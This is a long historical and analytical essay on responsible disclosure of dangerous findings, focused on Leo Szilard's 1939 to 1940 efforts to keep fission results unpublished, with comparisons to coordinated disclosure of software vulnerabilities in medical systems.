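# Responsible disclosure of dangerous discoveries in nuclear physics, computer security and AI research

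## What it means to withhold a dangerous finding

Responsible disclosure is the practice of deciding how much to publish about a discovery that others could use to do harm, whom to tell first and how long to wait. The phrase comes from computer security, where specialists now mostly call it coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Nuclear physicists faced the same problem in 1939 and 1940, before the phrase existed, and people who build or study AI models face it now.

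In March 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, and Walter Zinn ran an experiment at Columbia University to find out whether a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits. Physicists had known since January that a neutron striking the nucleus can split it. Szilard and Zinn placed 2.3 kilograms of uranium oxide near a source of slow neutrons and counted the pulses in a detector for fast ones. They saw about 50 a minute with the uranium exposed, but only 5 when a thin sheet of cadmium kept the slow neutrons away from it. From the difference, they calculated that each splitting nucleus releases about two neutrons, which they called a rough estimate (Szilard and Zinn, 1939, *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*). If the number was roughly right, uranium might become a new source of power, or a bomb. They dated their paper 16 March, the day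 after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and had to decide whether to publish it where any physicist in Germany could read it.

Security researchers can face the same choice in less dramatic settings. Early in 2026, three researchers at the company AISLE used an AI program to search the code of OpenEMR, medical-records software that over 100,000 healthcare providers use for more than 200 million patients. They found 38 flaws, the worst of which could have let an intruder copy or rewrite patients' records. If they had published the list at once, criminals could have used it before any clinic could protect itself, but if they had kept quiet, the flaws would have stayed in place for the next person to find. AISLE says it told the software's maintainers in mid-January, and that they released most of the fixes on 11 February and the rest in March. It published its write-up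 after that. The reporter who covered the case in SecurityWeek's *38 Vulnerabilities Found in OpenEMR Medical Software* knew of no public report of a real attack using an OpenEMR flaw, though he thought this might partly be because many clinics keep the software behind firewalls.

### Why science publishes by default

Academic physicists in 1939 were expected to publish their findings and needed a reason to keep them secret. *The Normative Structure of Science*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1942), gives the standard explanation. It describes four norms that scientists hold themselves to: they judge claims by impersonal criteria, treat findings as common property, answer to their peers rather than to private interest, and suspend belief until the evidence is in. The norm of common property matters most for disclosure. On Merton's account, it leaves discoverers no special right to control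 how others use a discovery. They own only the credit, which depends on publishing, so scientists fight bitterly over who was first.

"Secrecy is the antithesis of this norm," Merton wrote, citing Henry Cavendish, the English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. Scientists admire Cavendish's talent but feel he did something wrong. Merton quoted the novelist Aldous Huxley, who found such a man "selfish and anti-social". According to Merton, scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when there is no ulterior motive. He discussed modesty and patents as reasons for holding back, but not danger. In a footnote added after the war, he remarked that Hiroshima had made many more scientists aware of the consequences of their work, but he did not revise the norm.

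Publication also lets other experts find mistakes. Merton thought this scrutiny, more than any special honesty among scientists, explained why fraud was so rare. It catches honest errors too. For example, Szilard and Zinn estimated that each split nucleus released about two neutrons, and a competing team in Paris soon estimated between three and four. Because both estimates were published, readers could see how uncertain the number was. *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 Physics Today article by the historian Spencer Weart, gives the true value as about 2.5.

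Sambit Mallick's *Counter Norms* contrasts Merton's norm with scientists' habit of guarding new findings until they have secured priority. Weart describes much the same habit as centuries old. A careful scientist holds results back until they are ready, partly so that nobody can take a hint and get to the next result first. This kind of secrecy is part of preparing to publish, and it ends when the work is published. Someone who withholds a finding because it is dangerous may have no date in mind for releasing it, and risks losing the credit to a rival who publishes. When Szilard proposed withholding findings for this reason in the 1930s, leading British physicists found the idea entirely alien.

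### Fission and the chain reaction

Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus into two lighter ones. Otto Frisch (1939), in *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment*, likened it to a droplet dividing in two and gave the energy released as about 200 million electronvolts. Burning a fuel yields a few electronvolts per atom. Still, the energy from one nucleus is far too small to be useful. Producing power or an explosion requires a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one fission strike and split other nuclei, releasing more neutrons that do the same.

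Whether it keeps going depends on a single product:

k = (neutrons released per fission) × (share of them that cause another fission)

*Neutron multiplication factor*, a University of Idaho textbook chapter, defines the multiplication factor, k, as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction grows if k is above one, runs steadily if k is exactly one, and dies out if k is below one. Small differences in k have large effects. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, then after fifty generations there are about 5 at k = 0.9 and about 117,000 at k = 1.1. In an interview for Web of Stories, the physicist Edward Teller calculated that if every fission leads to two more, ten steps give a thousand neutrons and twenty give a million.

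The formula also shows why the measurement at Columbia was so sensitive. Many neutrons never cause a fission, because they escape from the material or a nucleus absorbs them without splitting. If each fission releases 2.5 neutrons, a chain reaction needs more than 40 percent of them to cause another fission. If each releases two, as the Columbia group estimated, it needs more than half, so a chain reaction looked only barely possible.

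One way to raise that share is to slow the neutrons down, because slow neutrons split uranium much more readily. Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus with an energy of around a million electronvolts. They lose some of it each time they bounce off a nucleus in a material called a moderator, and they lose more when the moderator's nuclei are light. Lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London give the target energy as 0.025 electronvolts and name carbon, in the form of graphite, as a good moderator.

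A moderator has to slow neutrons without absorbing them, and in 1939 it was unclear whether ordinary water could do this. In *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium*, Anderson, Fermi and Szilard (1939) lowered cans holding about 200 kilograms of uranium oxide into a large tank of water, which contained a manganese salt for counting the neutrons. They found about ten percent more neutrons with the uranium than with empty cans. From this they calculated that uranium emits perhaps 1.5 neutrons for every slow neutron it absorbs. The number per fission is higher, because uranium absorbs some neutrons without splitting. They concluded that a chain reaction was possible if something slowed the neutrons without absorbing many of them.

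Anderson and colleagues could not tell whether any mixture of uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction. With too much water, the hydrogen absorbs too many slow neutrons, and with too little, the uranium captures too many neutrons before they have slowed down. The team published these findings on 1 August 1939, a month before the war in Europe began.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

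Suppose a hospital's records program asks for a password when someone opens it, but the programmer forgot to repeat the check on the page that shows laboratory results. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone break the software's security. A working method of reading the results through that page is an exploit. A change the maker issues to add the check is a patch. Until a patch exists, the vulnerability is a zero-day, usually because the maker doesn't know about it and so has had zero days to work on it. The example is invented but typical, since most of the OpenEMR flaws resulted from missing or faulty checks on who may see or do what.

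A patch helps only the users who install it, and installing it in a hospital can take some work. In November 2026, the startup Calif found a critical flaw in the programming language Java, according to UA.News' *US hospitals update Java over critical vulnerability*, which relays a report by the news agency UPI. Oracle, Java's owner, released an update, and the US government's cybersecurity agency warned companies about the flaw. Hospital staff then had to scan their networks, medical devices and online applications to find out where they had Java.

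Some equipment never gets a patch. In 2021 the security company Armis found nine flaws in a brand of pneumatic tubes that carry blood, medication and laboratory samples around hospitals. The US health department's cybersecurity centre, HC3, reported in *PwnedPiper Impact on Healthcare* (2021) that over 3,000 hospitals were affected. According to Armis's *A Hole in the Tube* (2021), the company told the manufacturer, Swisslog, on 1 May. It went public three months later, by which time Swisslog had fixed eight of the nine flaws. But Swisslog no longer supported some older stations, and HC3 warned that updates for those might never come, so hospitals that still had them learned of the danger without getting a repair.

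A software maker can usually patch a flaw, so withholding the finding gives the maker time to remove most of the danger. The number of neutrons that uranium releases in fission can't be changed, so a physicist who withholds it gains only the time until someone else measures it.

### The options between silence and full publication

The finder of something dangerous can do more than print everything or say nothing. The main options run roughly from the most closed to the most open:

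| Option | What the finder does | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Keeps the finding from everyone, or tells only the maker and promises silence | Outsiders cannot check the finding or protect themselves |
| Closed circle | Shares it with a chosen group | One member who publishes ends the arrangement |
| Delay | Publishes on a later date, or after an event such as a patch | Someone else may find and use it in the meantime |
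| Staged release | Publishes in steps and watches for misuse between them | Nobody can take back a step that went wrong |
| Redaction | Publishes the result and leaves out the dangerous part | A skilled reader may fill the gap, and honest readers cannot check the work |
| Full disclosure | Publishes every detail at once | Attackers learn of it as early as defenders do |

People often combine these. The scheme that Szilard and his colleagues proposed to the French in spring 1939 combined a closed circle with a delay. Laboratories in four countries would exchange manuscripts, while journals would accept papers as usual but hold off printing them. A journal's record of when a paper arrived would protect its authors' claim to have been first, which answers part of Merton's point about credit.

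In software, it also matters who decides when a flaw is made public. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a taxonomy on the disclose.io blog, distinguishes two arrangements that begin with a private report to the maker. Under discretionary disclosure, the maker decides whether the public is ever told, and most bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders for reports, still require this. Under coordinated disclosure, publication normally follows once a patch is out. Discretionary disclosure lets a maker ignore a report and leave the flaw open for years without users knowing, and finders who lost patience with such makers turned to full disclosure to force them to act. Defenders of full disclosure also argue that users have a right to know about a risk so that they can take their own precautions, but those users may face attacks before a patch exists.

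Physicists have no equivalent of the software maker to whom a security researcher can report a flaw. In 1939, the people best able to judge a finding about uranium were other nuclear physicists, some of whom were competing for the same result. Any group that agreed to keep such findings secret therefore had to include people with a strong reason to break the agreement.

### The bare fact and the method

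In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when the information may cause harm or help someone cause it. Calling a finding an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it. Bostrom deliberately left aside how common such harms are and how they compare with the benefits of information.

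Bostrom's most useful distinction here is between data hazards and idea hazards. A data hazard is specific information, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon or the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, and one of his examples is using fission to make a bomb. A group that already has the people and equipment may be able to work out the details once it learns that something can be done.

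Redacting the method deals with a data hazard, but readers still learn that the thing is possible. How much that helps them depends on how much work remains, and for the atomic bomb a lot remained. Weart stresses that no single discovery showed how to build one. His partial list of the discoveries behind it has nine entries, of which physicists published five and withheld four. The neutron measurement of March 1939 is among the five. A competent reader could learn from it that a chain reaction was worth pursuing, but nearly nothing about how to turn one into a weapon. A software flaw often takes much less work to exploit, since an attacker who knows which part of a program is faulty can examine that part.

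Pointing to information that is already public can also do damage, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, so a warning that singles out a promising one saves the adversary work. The warning about Java had to name Java so that hospitals would know what to update, but attackers could read it too. Hiding information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it, and notes that an adversary who discovers that something is being hidden may infer that it is worth having. An adversary could infer the same if a physics journal suddenly stopped printing papers on uranium.

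## Szilard's attempt to get physicists to agree, 1933 to 1939

Szilard began trying to keep chain reactions secret years before anyone knew uranium could split. He took out a patent in 1934, wrote to the head of physics at Oxford in 1935, and in 1939 proposed a pact between laboratories in four countries. The pact came close to working but failed when the French refused.

### The idea of 1933 and the secret patent

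In September 1933, Szilard, who had left Germany that spring, read in a London newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Rutherford had good grounds for doing so. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) explains that physicists could already split light nuclei by firing protons at them, but so few protons hit their target that the experiment used far more energy than it released. In *Reminiscences* (1968), a set of interviews that his wife taped, Szilard recalled seeing a way round this while crossing a street. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would keep reacting without a machine to drive it.

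He didn't know of any such element. But he could vividly picture where the idea could lead, because the year before he had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. He wanted about £2,000 to have someone test the elements one by one, but he couldn't raise it. Patrick Blackett, a London physicist, told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England.

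In spring 1934 Szilard applied for a patent. An ordinary patent would have defeated his purpose, since an inventor gets exclusive rights in return for publishing the invention. But British law let the inventor of a weapon assign it to the Crown and request secrecy. Szilard split his application in two and gave the part about chain reactions to the Admiralty without payment. According to Restricted Data, a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein, the Patent Office accepted that part in March 1936 and did not publish it until September 1949.

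A secret patent could keep one document out of print and record that Szilard had the idea by a certain date, but it could not stop a physicist in Berlin or Paris from having the same idea or measuring the same property of uranium. Wellerstein doubts that Szilard expected it to. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, an April 2014 exchange with Katja Grace, he suggested that the main purpose was to get attention. A request for secrecy sent the idea through military channels, where technical and security officials would have to look at it, and Szilard hoped they would pay for experiments. Szilard's own explanation, which is compatible with Wellerstein's, was that he didn't want the idea to become public and that only the government could keep a patent secret.

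The officials who read it had little reason to act. Most of the patent describes reactions in which carbon and beryllium exchange neutrons, including "heavier" neutrons that nobody had observed. Wellerstein concludes that the patent describes no bomb and barely a reactor. A reader who had studied Szilard's papers disputed this in the comments on Wellerstein's post, quoting a line in which Szilard claims that he could produce an explosion if the material were thicker than a critical value. Even if that reader is right, Szilard had no evidence that any element would behave as he needed when he asked the Admiralty to keep the patent secret.

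On 21 December 1938, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he couldn't make the process work. He heard about fission a few weeks later, and on 26 January 1939 he cabled to cancel the withdrawal.

### The proposal to Lindemann

By 1935 Szilard had concluded that he also needed the cooperation of other physicists. He told one British professor that his ideas might cause an industrial revolution but could cause a disaster first, and that scientists in the field would need something like a conspiracy. According to Weart, Szilard set out the plan in a letter to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. Physicists would agree to share results in the "dangerous zone" only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries.

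Szilard predicted in the same letter that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late. The leading British physicists did think it premature, and they were right about the physics, since none of the mechanisms he had in mind would have worked. They also thought less of him for taking out patents, which looked to them like an attempt to make money and did not fit their idea of disinterested science. Patenting had been his first method of keeping the secret, and it made it harder for him to ask for help with the next one.

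Physicists had expressed worries about atomic energy before Szilard. Pierre Curie warned in his 1905 Nobel lecture, which Badash and colleagues quote, that radium could become very dangerous in criminal hands, though he expected more good than evil from new knowledge. Rutherford said in 1916 that he hoped nobody would learn to release the atom's energy until people had learned to live in peace. Szilard went further by proposing what physicists should do about the danger.

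### "Nuts!"

Szilard learned of fission in January 1939 from his friend Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, at Princeton. He saw at once that the fragments of a split uranium nucleus should emit neutrons, and he wanted to reach the two people most likely to have the same idea. One was Enrico Fermi, who had left Italy because its race laws affected his Jewish wife, and had just arrived at Columbia. The other was Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who with his wife Irène Curie had discovered in 1934 how to make atoms radioactive.

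Szilard caught a cold and spent a week or more in bed. By the time he recovered, Fermi had worked out the possibility of a chain reaction for himself and talked about it at a private meeting in Washington. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a Columbia colleague, to tell Fermi that these things ought to stay secret. Rabi came back with Fermi's answer, which was "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask what he meant. Fermi said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, and when Rabi pressed him, he put it at ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

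Szilard later thought that this conversation had already exposed the whole disagreement. Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down something that would probably not happen, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would happen and taking precautions. They hardly differed about the evidence, so another experiment might not have led them to agree.

### The letter to Joliot

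In late January, a secretary at Columbia opened a telegram by mistake. Hans Halban, who worked with Joliot, had sent it to tell George Placzek, a physicist who had just been in Paris, that Joliot's experiments were secret. Szilard took this to mean that the French were working on fission and keeping quiet about it, as scientists ordinarily do to protect their lead over rivals. Weart thinks he misread the telegram. Joliot had not begun his fission experiments when Placzek left Paris, and nobody now knows what the telegram was about. Szilard was still right that Joliot was working on fission or soon would be.

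Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction would be possible. This might lead to bombs, which would be extremely dangerous, particularly in the hands of certain governments. He suggested that physicists should perhaps take steps to keep the subject out of print, but he did not ask Joliot to withhold anything. He said that nobody in New York had reached a conclusion, that he would send a cable if they agreed on any steps, and that the letter was only meant to explain the cable if it came. He also asked for Joliot's opinion on secrecy.

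Joliot didn't reply. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said he was trying to understand what happens in uranium fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and asked for help in placing another Italian refugee. He did not mention secrecy. To Joliot in Paris, it must have looked as though one refugee with no job at Columbia was worried about publication, while Columbia's leading physicist was pressing on with fission research.

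### March 1939

Szilard and Zinn's experiment on 3 March showed that fission releases neutrons, and Fermi's group found the same by another method. Both groups sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, but had not decided whether to let it publish them. Three days later Szilard met Fermi in Washington with Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, who worked there. Szilard and Teller wanted secrecy. Fermi found the idea repugnant because he thought publication was basic to scientific morality. After a long discussion he said that "after all this is a democracy", and that he would go along with the majority. He arranged for Columbia to ask the journal to hold the papers indefinitely.

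The two-to-one vote was a weak basis for suppressing a discovery, and it depended on Teller, who was not a member of the Columbia group. Rabi later told George Pegram, the head of the physics department, that Szilard was the only person in the group who wanted to withhold anything.

The agreement lasted little longer than the meeting. Before Szilard could send Joliot the promised cable, he learned that Joliot, Halban and their colleague Lew Kowarski had published a note in *Nature* reporting that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. Weart dates the note to 16 March and Szilard's editors date it to 18 March, both before the vote.

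Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that the French had shown only that fission releases some neutrons, and had not yet published how many. He also thought the Columbia group could put pressure on Joliot by continuing to withhold its results. The Americans would see Joliot's results while he could not see theirs, and he would have to agree to withhold his own. This would work only if Joliot valued the American results more than being first in print. Fermi was not convinced but agreed to let Pegram decide, and Pegram was slow to do so.

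### How the pact was supposed to work

While Pegram hesitated, Szilard and his friends tried to secure the agreement without him. One of them, the Austrian émigré physicist Victor Weisskopf, was a close friend of Halban's, so on 31 March they cabled the French under his name. They told them that the Columbia physicists had sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but had agreed to delay publication, and asked whether Joliot would do the same.

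The cable proposed an important improvement to the 1935 plan. Journals would delay printing each paper but record when it arrived, to protect its author's priority. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts, so participating physicists would still have expert readers to catch their mistakes. They would give up the wider audience and public credit during the delay.

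The least developed part of the plan was how long the papers would be withheld. Journals were to hold them until it was certain that publishing them would do no harm, but the cable did not specify who would decide this or give a date. The only penalty for leaving was losing access to the manuscripts.

Journal editors made the plan more practical. John Tate edited the *Physical Review*, which received nearly every important American physics paper. Once he knew about the plan, he could put anyone who submitted work on fission neutrons in touch with the group, so Szilard didn't have to guess who might be working on the problem. Weisskopf also cabled Blackett to ask whether *Nature* and the Royal Society's *Proceedings* could delay such papers too, and Wigner asked the Cambridge theorist Paul Dirac to support the request. Blackett, who had been discouraging a few years earlier, promptly agreed,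 as did John Cockcroft, another British physicist. They expected both journals to cooperate.

In Washington, a group at the Carnegie Institution that had also seen neutrons from uranium promised to withhold future papers. Maurice Goldhaber at the University of Illinois joined too.

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, was visiting the United States and had serious doubts about the attempt. He thought that fission was very unlikely to produce a devastating explosion, that nobody could keep truly important results from military experts, and that the matter was already public. He went along anyway, and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to cable him before publishing anything on the subject. Weart adds that Bohr apparently did not post it right away.

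Most of these promises depended on other people's promises. Wigner explained to Dirac that the Americans were willing to hold back, but knew they would lose out if scientists elsewhere published. Each physicist would lose little by keeping quiet if everyone expected the others to do the same, but if anyone doubted this, the safest course was to publish first. Any one laboratory could also end the secrecy for all, so the decision fell to whichever laboratory thought publication least dangerous, a problem now known as the unilateralist's curse.

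### Why the number of neutrons mattered

By the end of March, the only thing left to keep secret was the average number of neutrons that each fission releases. Every physicist who had read the French note knew that a chain reaction was conceivable, but could not judge whether it was likely without that number.

Columbia estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, so more than half of them would have to cause another fission to sustain a chain reaction. The Paris team was about to report three to four, in which case between a quarter and a third would be enough. The Paris figure therefore made a chain reaction in uranium look promising, while Columbia's made it look marginal.

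The number was also hard to measure. An experimenter had to fire many neutrons at the uranium and then detect the few extra ones that fission added. This took ingenuity, a powerful radioactive source and enough interest in chain reactions to try. Weart knows of only two groups running experiments of this kind at the time, Joliot's and Columbia's. With so few people able to make the measurement, a pact had some chance of keeping the number secret for a while. But Joliot, as the head of one of the two groups, had something close to a veto over it.

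### The French reasons

The French replied around 5 April that they had received Szilard's letter but not the cable it promised, and that the proposal of 31 March was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had learned the previous week that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about the Carnegie group's work.

The complaint about the cable was fair, because under Szilard's arrangement no cable meant the French could publish. Kowarski recalled that when weeks passed without one, they assumed the physicists in New York had dropped the idea, and published. The French broke no agreement with their March note, because nobody had yet asked them to withhold it. But this excuses only that note. They had still not published the number of neutrons when Weisskopf's cable arrived, and they could have withheld it.

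The news story was a weaker reason, because it rested on a mistake. The physicist Richard Roberts and his Carnegie colleagues had seen neutrons that the radioactive fragments emit some seconds after fission, which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Science Service had reported this with some care in February, but its release of 16 March described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie result. Joliot's team had very probably seen the release, and would have read that the Americans had beaten them to a discovery the Americans had not made. Szilard explained the difference by cable the next day, added that the Carnegie group had promised to cooperate, and asked again whether the French would delay. Joliot replied, "question studied my opinion is to publish now". If the news story had been the main obstacle, the correction ought to have made some difference. Joliot may not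 have trusted a correction from Szilard, who had every reason to play down the leak, but it seems more likely that he had other reasons for his decision.

Weart reconstructs those reasons from the team members' later recollections. Joliot believed strongly in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. This principle can't be tested against events as the other reasons can, although Fermi held much the same one and still agreed to delay publication when he was outvoted.

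The French also feared that if they held back, others would publish and eclipse them. This risk was smaller than it looked, because their only direct competitors had already asked for their own papers to be held, and the journals would record who had submitted first. But the French had to take this on trust, without confirmation from Fermi, whose February letter had suggested otherwise. As far as they knew, two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting an unprecedented pact. Weart thinks the French might have found it more believable if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Szilard could hardly have persuaded Fermi to do so, since Fermi didn't believe in the plan himself.

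The scheme also did not address the French physicists' worry about funding. They wanted to develop nuclear power for industry, and expected to have trouble paying for it if they were not the first to publish. A dated manuscript held by a journal editor settles priority among physicists once it is published, but it does not help to persuade funders before then. Szilard seems to have recognised the problem, since he later proposed a fund to compensate young physicists who gave up publishing.

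Another objection was that copies circulated in four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union, whose physicists surely already understood the importance of chain reactions. Fermi and Bohr had made much the same point. The pact did not last long enough to test its secrecy. Still, the objection conflates knowing that something is possible with acting on it. German physicists had known about fission since the start of the year, but the approaches to the German government that Weart describes came only after the French had published their number.

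Finally, Joliot's team did not expect anyone to build an atomic bomb for many years, if ever. According to Badash and colleagues, nuclear physicists in 1939 thought that if anyone ever built one, it would be the next generation. This was a sound judgement given what they knew. Physicists were imagining a bomb made of many tons of natural uranium, and Weart agrees that such a weapon was not going to be built. The danger came from a design that neither Joliot's team nor Szilard had thought of. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating out the rare form of uranium that splits most readily.

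### Who ended it

Accounts disagree about how far Joliot was responsible for the failure. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history of 1945, says that leading American and British physicists agreed but Joliot refused, "apparently" because of one letter to the *Physical Review* sent in before all the Americans had joined. It does not identify the letter, which was probably the Carnegie group's, judging by the French cable. Weart gives a longer list of motives, which makes this explanation seem inadequate. The history also lists Fermi among the physicists who tried to restrict publication, whereas Weart and Szilard both say he opposed the restriction but went along when outvoted.

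Szilard gave two explanations for the failure of his attempt. In *America 1938 through November 1940*, a draft for his memoirs, he wrote that it collapsed when Joliot published and declined to cooperate. In the taped interviews he put more weight on Columbia, where Pegram decided after a few weeks to publish everything. By Szilard's account, Pegram did so because of a misunderstanding. Rabi had visited Illinois, found that Goldhaber knew about Columbia's results, and concluded that the secret was out. In fact Szilard had told Goldhaber himself and sworn him to secrecy. Nobody had a list of the pact's members, so it was easy for Rabi to mistake Goldhaber's knowledge for a leak.

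Weart has the fullest evidence, since he used letters and cables from several archives as well as interviews, while Szilard was speaking from memory some twenty years later. Weart concludes that the French physicists' reply and earlier note doomed the plan. But he also finds that Pegram judged secrecy hopeless without knowing how much support Szilard had gathered elsewhere. With Fermi opposed and Pegram badly informed, the pact might have failed in New York even if Joliot had agreed to it.

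### After the April paper

On 7 April, the day Weart gives for the last exchange of cables, the French sent *Nature* their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which was published on 22 April. The *Physical Review* had already printed the Columbia papers, with their rough figure of two, in its 15 April issue. Weart nevertheless credits the French paper with convincing many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. A plausible reason is that its estimate was too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was.

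In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. Szilard had described a chain reaction to him years before, but Thomson had not been enthusiastic. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and at about the same time Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists also wrote to their Academy of Sciences about uranium around then. Weart is less sure that the French paper prompted them, but thinks it may have. Official research programmes followed in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

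If Joliot had agreed, the pact could probably have delayed these programmes but not prevented them. The discovery of fission and the fact that it releases neutrons were already public. Paris and Columbia had found those neutrons independently within weeks of each other, and a third group would presumably have measured the number released per fission sooner or later. With war less than five months away, a delay might have mattered a good deal, but nobody can say how long it would have been.

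### Grace's assessment

In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, published Grace's 72-page study of whether Szilard had foreseen nuclear weapons and reduced the danger. MIRI's *New report* summarises her conclusions and notes that nobody had separately vetted them.

Grace says Szilard correctly predicted several things, including that a chain reaction was possible and that it could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. She is unsure whether he meant the patent to keep the technology secret or to bring it to the military's attention, and finds that it did neither. She rates his other efforts at secrecy more highly, because he got physicists to withhold many sensitive results and encouraged others to do the same. She thinks his efforts probably slowed the German project, on average across the ways things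 could have gone. They may have made little difference in the end, since the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

MIRI's summary says that Joliot's April paper caused "multiple world powers to initiate nuclear weapons programs", which goes further than the evidence in Weart. Weart describes government-supported research into nuclear energy, and is tentative about the Soviet case. The difference matters for judging how much harm the paper did, because much of this early research was meant to find out whether a bomb was possible. The summary also describes the secrecy effort as largely ending with Joliot's refusal, but the withheld results that seem to have mattered most came a year later, in 1940.

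Szilard also approached the American government through Albert Einstein, who in August 1939 signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium that autumn. Grace finds no sign that the committee caused the American programme's later acceleration. Wellerstein agrees, and told Grace that the turning point came in 1941, when British scientists persuaded senior Americans that a bomb was feasible.

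Wellerstein thinks the campaign against publication was the most important thing Szilard did, even though it failed in 1939. It got physicists thinking about secrecy in practical terms and led to the system for reviewing papers that they set up in 1940. Pegram, who had ruled in favour of publishing everything, sat on the committee that decided which uranium papers to hold back.

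## The 1940 review committee and what its secrecy achieved

By the summer of 1940, American physicists were letting a committee of colleagues read their papers on uranium before publication, and they delayed publication when the committee asked, although no law required them to. Fermi and Pegram had thought this pointless a year earlier.

The war had already removed the obstacle that made the 1939 pact fail. Weart reports that after September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission and anything else of even remote military interest, so an American who kept quiet no longer had to worry that Joliot would publish first. But physicists in neutral countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, still published almost as freely as before.

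### Papers withheld one at a time

Szilard began by withholding his own work. On 6 February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a short letter on chain reactions in a mixture of uranium and carbon, and asked the editor, Tate, not to print it until he had checked with Washington. Madeline Mitchell (1940), who managed publications at the American Institute of Physics, replied that she would keep the manuscript in her office until he released it. A much longer paper followed on 14 February, with detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor. In it, Szilard concluded that there was a strong possibility of making one work. Tate accepted the paper in April, but Szilard asked him to hold that one too.

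Szilard would have preferred the government to take charge. He raised the matter with the uranium committee that Roosevelt had set up, but its meeting on 27 April produced only a suggestion from an observer, Admiral Harold Bowen, that the physicists censor themselves. In May Szilard nevertheless told Tate that Lyman Briggs, the committee's chairman, had asked him to delay both manuscripts. Szilard's letters suggest that he had helped to arrange this request. He sent Briggs a copy of his letter to Tate and said it followed the course he and Briggs had decided on.

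In late April he also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who had worked with Fermi on fission from the beginning, to hold back his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, although it was already in proof.

Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile been measuring how strongly carbon absorbs slow neutrons. Carbon, in the form of graphite, seemed to be the only practical moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. But a neutron must bounce off carbon nuclei about a hundred times to slow down enough, so even slight absorption would remove too many neutrons. Anderson and Fermi found that carbon's absorption cross section, the effective target area each nucleus presents to a passing neutron, was extremely small. Smyth, in the official history *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, cites a letter of 15 May 1940 reporting that carbon absorbed appreciably less than physicists had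 thought and would therefore probably work as a moderator.

Szilard suggested that Fermi not publish the number. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. Then Pegram, who in 1939 had decided in favour of publishing everything, had second thoughts and asked Fermi to keep the result secret. Fermi's principles had not changed, but he agreed out of deference to Pegram as the head of his department.

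In late May, Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard his paper "Atomic Energy from U238". Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which slow neutrons do not split. They do split uranium-235, but it makes up less than one percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from uranium-238, because the two are the same element and behave alike chemically. Turner pointed out that uranium-238 could still be useful, because a nucleus that absorbs a neutron becomes unstable and changes in steps into a new element, which he predicted would split as readily as uranium-235. Physicists later named this element plutonium. Ordinary chemistry can separate it from uranium because it is a different element.

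Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. He thought the idea too speculative to do harm, but left it to someone else to judge. He also complained that he could not see the principle behind the secrecy, since newspapers had widely covered work on separating uranium's isotopes. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, and implied that there was an official effort to withhold papers, though none existed yet. Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay his paper.

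All four pieces of work stayed out of print because Szilard happened to know about them and could reach the author or the author's superior, but he could not stop a paper he had not heard of.

### The letter from Berkeley

On 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of the University of California at Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found element 93, now called neptunium. This was the first step in the chain that Turner had predicted, and Weart calls it the most essential one. A physicist interested in fission could read the letter and ask what neptunium turns into and whether the product would split.

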